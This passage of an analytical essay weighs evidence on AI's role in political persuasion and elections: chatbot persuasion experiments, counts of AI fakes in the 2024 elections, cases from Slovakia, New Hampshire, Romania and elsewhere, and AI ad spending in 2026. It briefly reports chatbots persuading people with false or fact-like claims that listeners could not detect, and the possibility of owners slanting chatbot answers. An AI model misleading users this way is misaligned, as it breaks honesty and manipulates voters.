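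*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 participants, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and real campaign ads. In the first, on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, both the chatbot and a video raised support by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter outside the experiment would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, depending on how people were recruited to talk to it, and $100 with advertising.

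The chatbot looks cheaper only because of an uneven assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep its full effect outside the experiment and that an ad would keep 1% of it. The median guess among the 12 experts they surveyed was 14% for ads. Applying that figure to their costs reverses the ranking:

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share of the experimental effect kept | Cost per persuaded voter |
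|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 14% | about $7 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through a survey panel | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Facebook's owner, Meta | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Meta | $3.68 | 14% | about $526 |

Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active American users. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an ad offering a dollar for a conversation, and 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. By contrast, a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people. Simon and Altay's argument about attention is strong for a campaign that has to find its own audience.

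The argument is much weaker for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a chatbot's owner could slant its answers at almost no extra cost. Simon and Altay said they could not rule this out, but they expected people to notice all but the subtlest attempts and a public and legal backlash to follow.

They also doubted that AI companions would change people's political views, since romantic partners rarely argue each other into new ones. But couples tend to start out with similar politics, and few spouses try to change a vote by making dozens of claims in 15 minutes. The chatbots in these experiments changed people's opinions without any prior relationship with them.

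Another reassuring point was that AI persuades mostly with facts. Simon and Altay wrote that a persuasive companion could do more good than harm if it was more accurate than the people its user would otherwise talk to. The results from Costello and colleagues weaken this part of the reply most, because their chatbots persuaded people with claims that only looked like facts. The reply also relies on people checking whether a message is plausible and well argued. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that whether listeners felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Even people who are good at judging arguments may be unable to check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

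The conspiracy experiments suggest that susceptibility is not confined to the partisan minority that seeks out misinformation. Political identity did not predict who changed their mind, but people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction. The experiments do not show that AI can convert people who firmly reject a theory, because everyone in them began unsure. They also do not weaken the point about attention, since they too relied on recruited participants who had agreed to talk.

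### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Realistic fakes could also do damage by making people doubt what is real. Simon, Altay and Mercier replied in 2023 that the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from dismissing real evidence as fake, does not depend on AI. Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of him boasting about groping women, by 2017, years before the current generation of AI tools. They argued that the success of such a denial depends mainly on partisanship and how much people already trust the person making it.

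The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but largely failed when it was a video. This result partly supports the 2023 reply, because politicians can call a written report fake without AI. It also suggests that denials failed against video because people still trusted video, and the experiments took place before AI video was good and common enough to give people much reason to doubt it.

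There is little evidence that fakes reduce trust in real footage. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment from 2024 in which seeing a deepfake made people find media of all kinds less credible, even after the researchers revealed that it was fake. Participants saw a single short clip, and nobody tested them again, so the effect may have been brief. As of July 2025, Simon and Altay knew of no systematic research showing that the "it's just AI" defence had worked widely on major political stories.

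"Misinformation reloaded?" predicts that people who become more suspicious will rely more on sources they already trust, and points out that investigators can compare a disputed image with other pictures of the same event. Both protections favour established news organisations. A bystander who films police violence and posts it from an unknown account may have the only recording and no reputation to support it, so growing suspicion of video would hurt that person far more than it would hurt the BBC.

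## What did AI do in the elections of 2023 to 2026?

Simon and Altay note that nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, in the first long run of elections after ChatGPT appeared. Fact-checkers and researchers looked for AI-made falsehoods and found far fewer than the warnings had suggested. Campaigns then used AI more openly, and before the US midterms of November 2026 they spent well over $100 million showing voters ads made with it.

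### The 2024 counts

People arguing about AI's role in the 2024 elections repeatedly cite four counts. Meta published a count for its own platforms in December 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, catalogued false claims about the US election. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected WhatsApp messages from users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and reported the results in Nature. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for viral AI-made disinformation and deepfakes.

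| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | AI content on elections, politics and social topics, as a share of all misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections | Under 1% |
| News Literacy Project | Items using generative AI, as a share of catalogued falsehoods about the US election | About 6% |
| Garimella and Chauchard | Messages with AI-generated content, as a share of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
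| Alan Turing Institute | Viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 in the UK election, 11 in the EU and French elections |

Meta's figure is the least informative. It compares political AI content with false claims on every subject, including health and celebrities, so AI's share of political misinformation was probably higher. If a third of those claims were political, for example, that share could have been close to 3%. Nobody can easily repeat the count, because Meta and X have since replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper.

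The WhatsApp count comes closest to measuring reach, since Garimella and Chauchard chose messages that people had forwarded many times. Only about 20 of these messages contained AI content. The Turing Institute's counts don't include a total for all falsehoods, so we can't tell from them whether AI fakes were rare by comparison. Its researchers found no sign that the fakes had changed an election result, and worried more about voters' confusion over what was real and about abuse of politicians.

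Cheap fakes were much more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project found them seven times as often as AI content, and in Bangladesh they outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one. In India, someone used ordinary video editing to cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

### Seventy-eight cases

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their 2023 forecast against events. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and judged whether anyone had meant to deceive. For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert or a voice actor.

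Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections that they reviewed. Some of these were satire or wrong answers from chatbots. In 19 of the 22 cases from campaigns and their supporters, the aim seemed to be to improve campaign material rather than to spread false information. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid reprisals from the government.

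The other 39 cases included four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that reproducing any of the 39 without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. One did not involve AI, since its makers had hired an actor.

The estimate supports the claim that AI gave deceivers little they could not already buy. But it gives the cost of one item at a time, and only for items that people actually made. A political party can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price might well deter a teenager with a grudge, and hiring an editor takes longer than typing a request. The database is also incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that 78 cases worldwide was surprisingly few and that many might be missing, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began earlier, had only 133.

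Sorting cases by deceptive intent also leaves out propaganda that makes no false claim. In Indonesia, the campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI to draw him as a likable cartoon. The Golkar party, which backed him, released a video in which an AI-generated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024). Viewers knew that Suharto was dead, so if the video influenced them, it did so without deceiving them about who was speaking.

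### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Three cases have carried much of the argument that AI has already disrupted elections.

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The clip appeared during a legally required pre-election silence, which made it harder to answer. Šimečka's party lost by about five points after polls had shown a close race. The clip was probably made with AI, but no study has shown that it moved enough votes to change the result. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in the Misinformation Review in 2024 that commentators had paid too much attention to the technology and too little to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and to the politicians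 who spread falsehoods themselves.

In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice in a robocall telling thousands of people not to vote in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. Biden still won easily as a write-in candidate. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a fixed recording, which an impersonator could have made, and that it worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*) and later fined the consultant $6 million.

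Romania's election had the highest stakes of these cases, but the evidence about AI's role is the thinnest. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, came first. The court's ruling referred to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. But the intelligence documents released beforehand mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, and did not show that generative AI had produced the result. Romania is a better example of how much it can matter to reach many voters cheaply, whether people or AI write the posts.

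### Ireland and the Netherlands in 2025

Ireland's presidential election of October 2025 had a case much like Slovakia's. Days before the vote, a realistic deepfake of a news bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced it, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. She had been well ahead, so the case is weak evidence of what such a fake could do in a tight race. It does show that a well-known candidate and a functioning press can correct one quickly.

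Before the Dutch parliamentary election the same month, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked which party suited each one. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders' far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. They hardly ever recommended some other parties, even for voters whose views matched those parties' positions exactly.

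A count of viral fakes would not include this kind of advice. The Dutch test did not measure how many people followed the advice. Companies can avoid the problem by restricting their chatbots' answers about elections, as Google and OpenAI did late in the 2024 US campaign, while Perplexity, a rival, kept answering.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, began counting AI ads in May 2026. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) includes any ad generated or enhanced with AI. The researchers found the ads through disclaimers, press reports and their own viewing, and took the spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the project's October totals.

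| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of roughly $60,000 or less. Because that total was so small, the multiple overstates the change in what voters saw. Spending on all political advertising had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of it.

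The true share is higher, since the researchers count only the AI use they can recognise. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* says they catch obvious deepfakes, such as Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back as he holds a pile of cash, but miss subtler uses. But the method also counts everything spent on an ad, even if AI supplied only part of the imagery.

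Nearly all this money went on getting the ads seen. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the expensive part, because campaigns that could make ads almost for free still had to pay for airtime. It fits the claim about demand less well, because people watching a ball game were not looking for attack ads.

The spending totals do not show how many of the ads were false. Some were openly artificial. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) says that cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, worked more like memes than deepfakes. Others were harder to classify, including several about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

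In one ad, Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, published the ad online, where it drew millions of views. Few viewers can have thought the performance was real, but they may have taken the lyrics as a fair account of his views. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an 85-second video in which a lifelike Talarico reads his real old social media posts and makes invented comments about them. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* notes that the video carried an "AI GENERATED" label, which critics called easy to miss.

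In Wesleyan's September count, 69% of AI ads carried no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Sponsors spent about 60% more on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one. An unlabelled ad isn't necessarily deceptive, and no federal law requires a label. State rules differ, and many are looser for satire, which gives campaigns a reason to call an ad satire when someone complains. A Republican campaign for governor of New York called its ad satire after Democrats asked election officials to investigate it.

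AI also helped campaigns in ways that don't show up in counts of ads. Republican strategists used it to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for shifts in opinion, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). One operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. Such calls would bring the conversational persuasion seen in experiments into a real campaign, although voters could hang up.

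### From counts to effects

Before the midterms, strategists and experts told The Express Tribune that the AI ads appeared to be working. Afterwards, Javaid (2026) concluded the opposite in an NPR article, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican-affiliated groups had placed 90% of the AI ads, but Republicans suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked, won his seat.

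Those results don't show that the ads failed. The party holding the White House usually loses ground at midterms, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to take risks such as running AI ads, which would make the ads look ineffective even if they helped. *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, in The New York Times, describes a school board race in Ohio where three men ran AI clips of their female opponents saying outrageous things, and lost. The clips may have put voters off, or the women might have won whether or not the clips ran. Likewise, Prabowo's victory in Indonesia is no evidence that AI cartoons and an AI recreation of a dead dictator won him the election.

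Low counts are weak evidence too, because people can count only the AI content they recognise. When The Texas Tribune (2026) examined ads in the state's primaries, it used detection software that makes errors and looked for visual clues such as blurred signs and an oddly folded flag. Better models produce fewer of these clues, and written text has none. If fact-checkers recognised only one AI item in five and filed the rest as ordinary falsehoods, the News Literacy Project's 6% would really be 30%. Nobody knows the detection rate, but it has probably fallen since 2024.

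Even a correct count would not measure influence, because the Slovak clip and an AI picture that a dozen people saw each count as one item. Weighting each item by its audience would help, but an item's effect also depends on who sees it and when.

Simon and Altay reply that large-scale effects would have left traces, and that none have been found. They have good reason to expect small effects from advertising in particular. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. When another team removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, it found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Unless AI makes an ad much more persuasive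 than a conventional one, $187 million of AI ads should not have moved many votes between the parties. The effect on primaries and local races is less certain, because voters there often can't rely on party loyalty to choose a candidate.

The reply is a strong answer to predictions of an upheaval but a weaker one to the possibility of a small effect, which Simon and Altay concede they cannot exclude. One study they cite followed an eight-month online ad campaign aimed at two million persuadable American voters and found small changes in turnout, which the researchers could distinguish from zero only because the experiment was so large. An AI campaign with the same effect would not be visible in polls or results, but it could still decide a close enough race.
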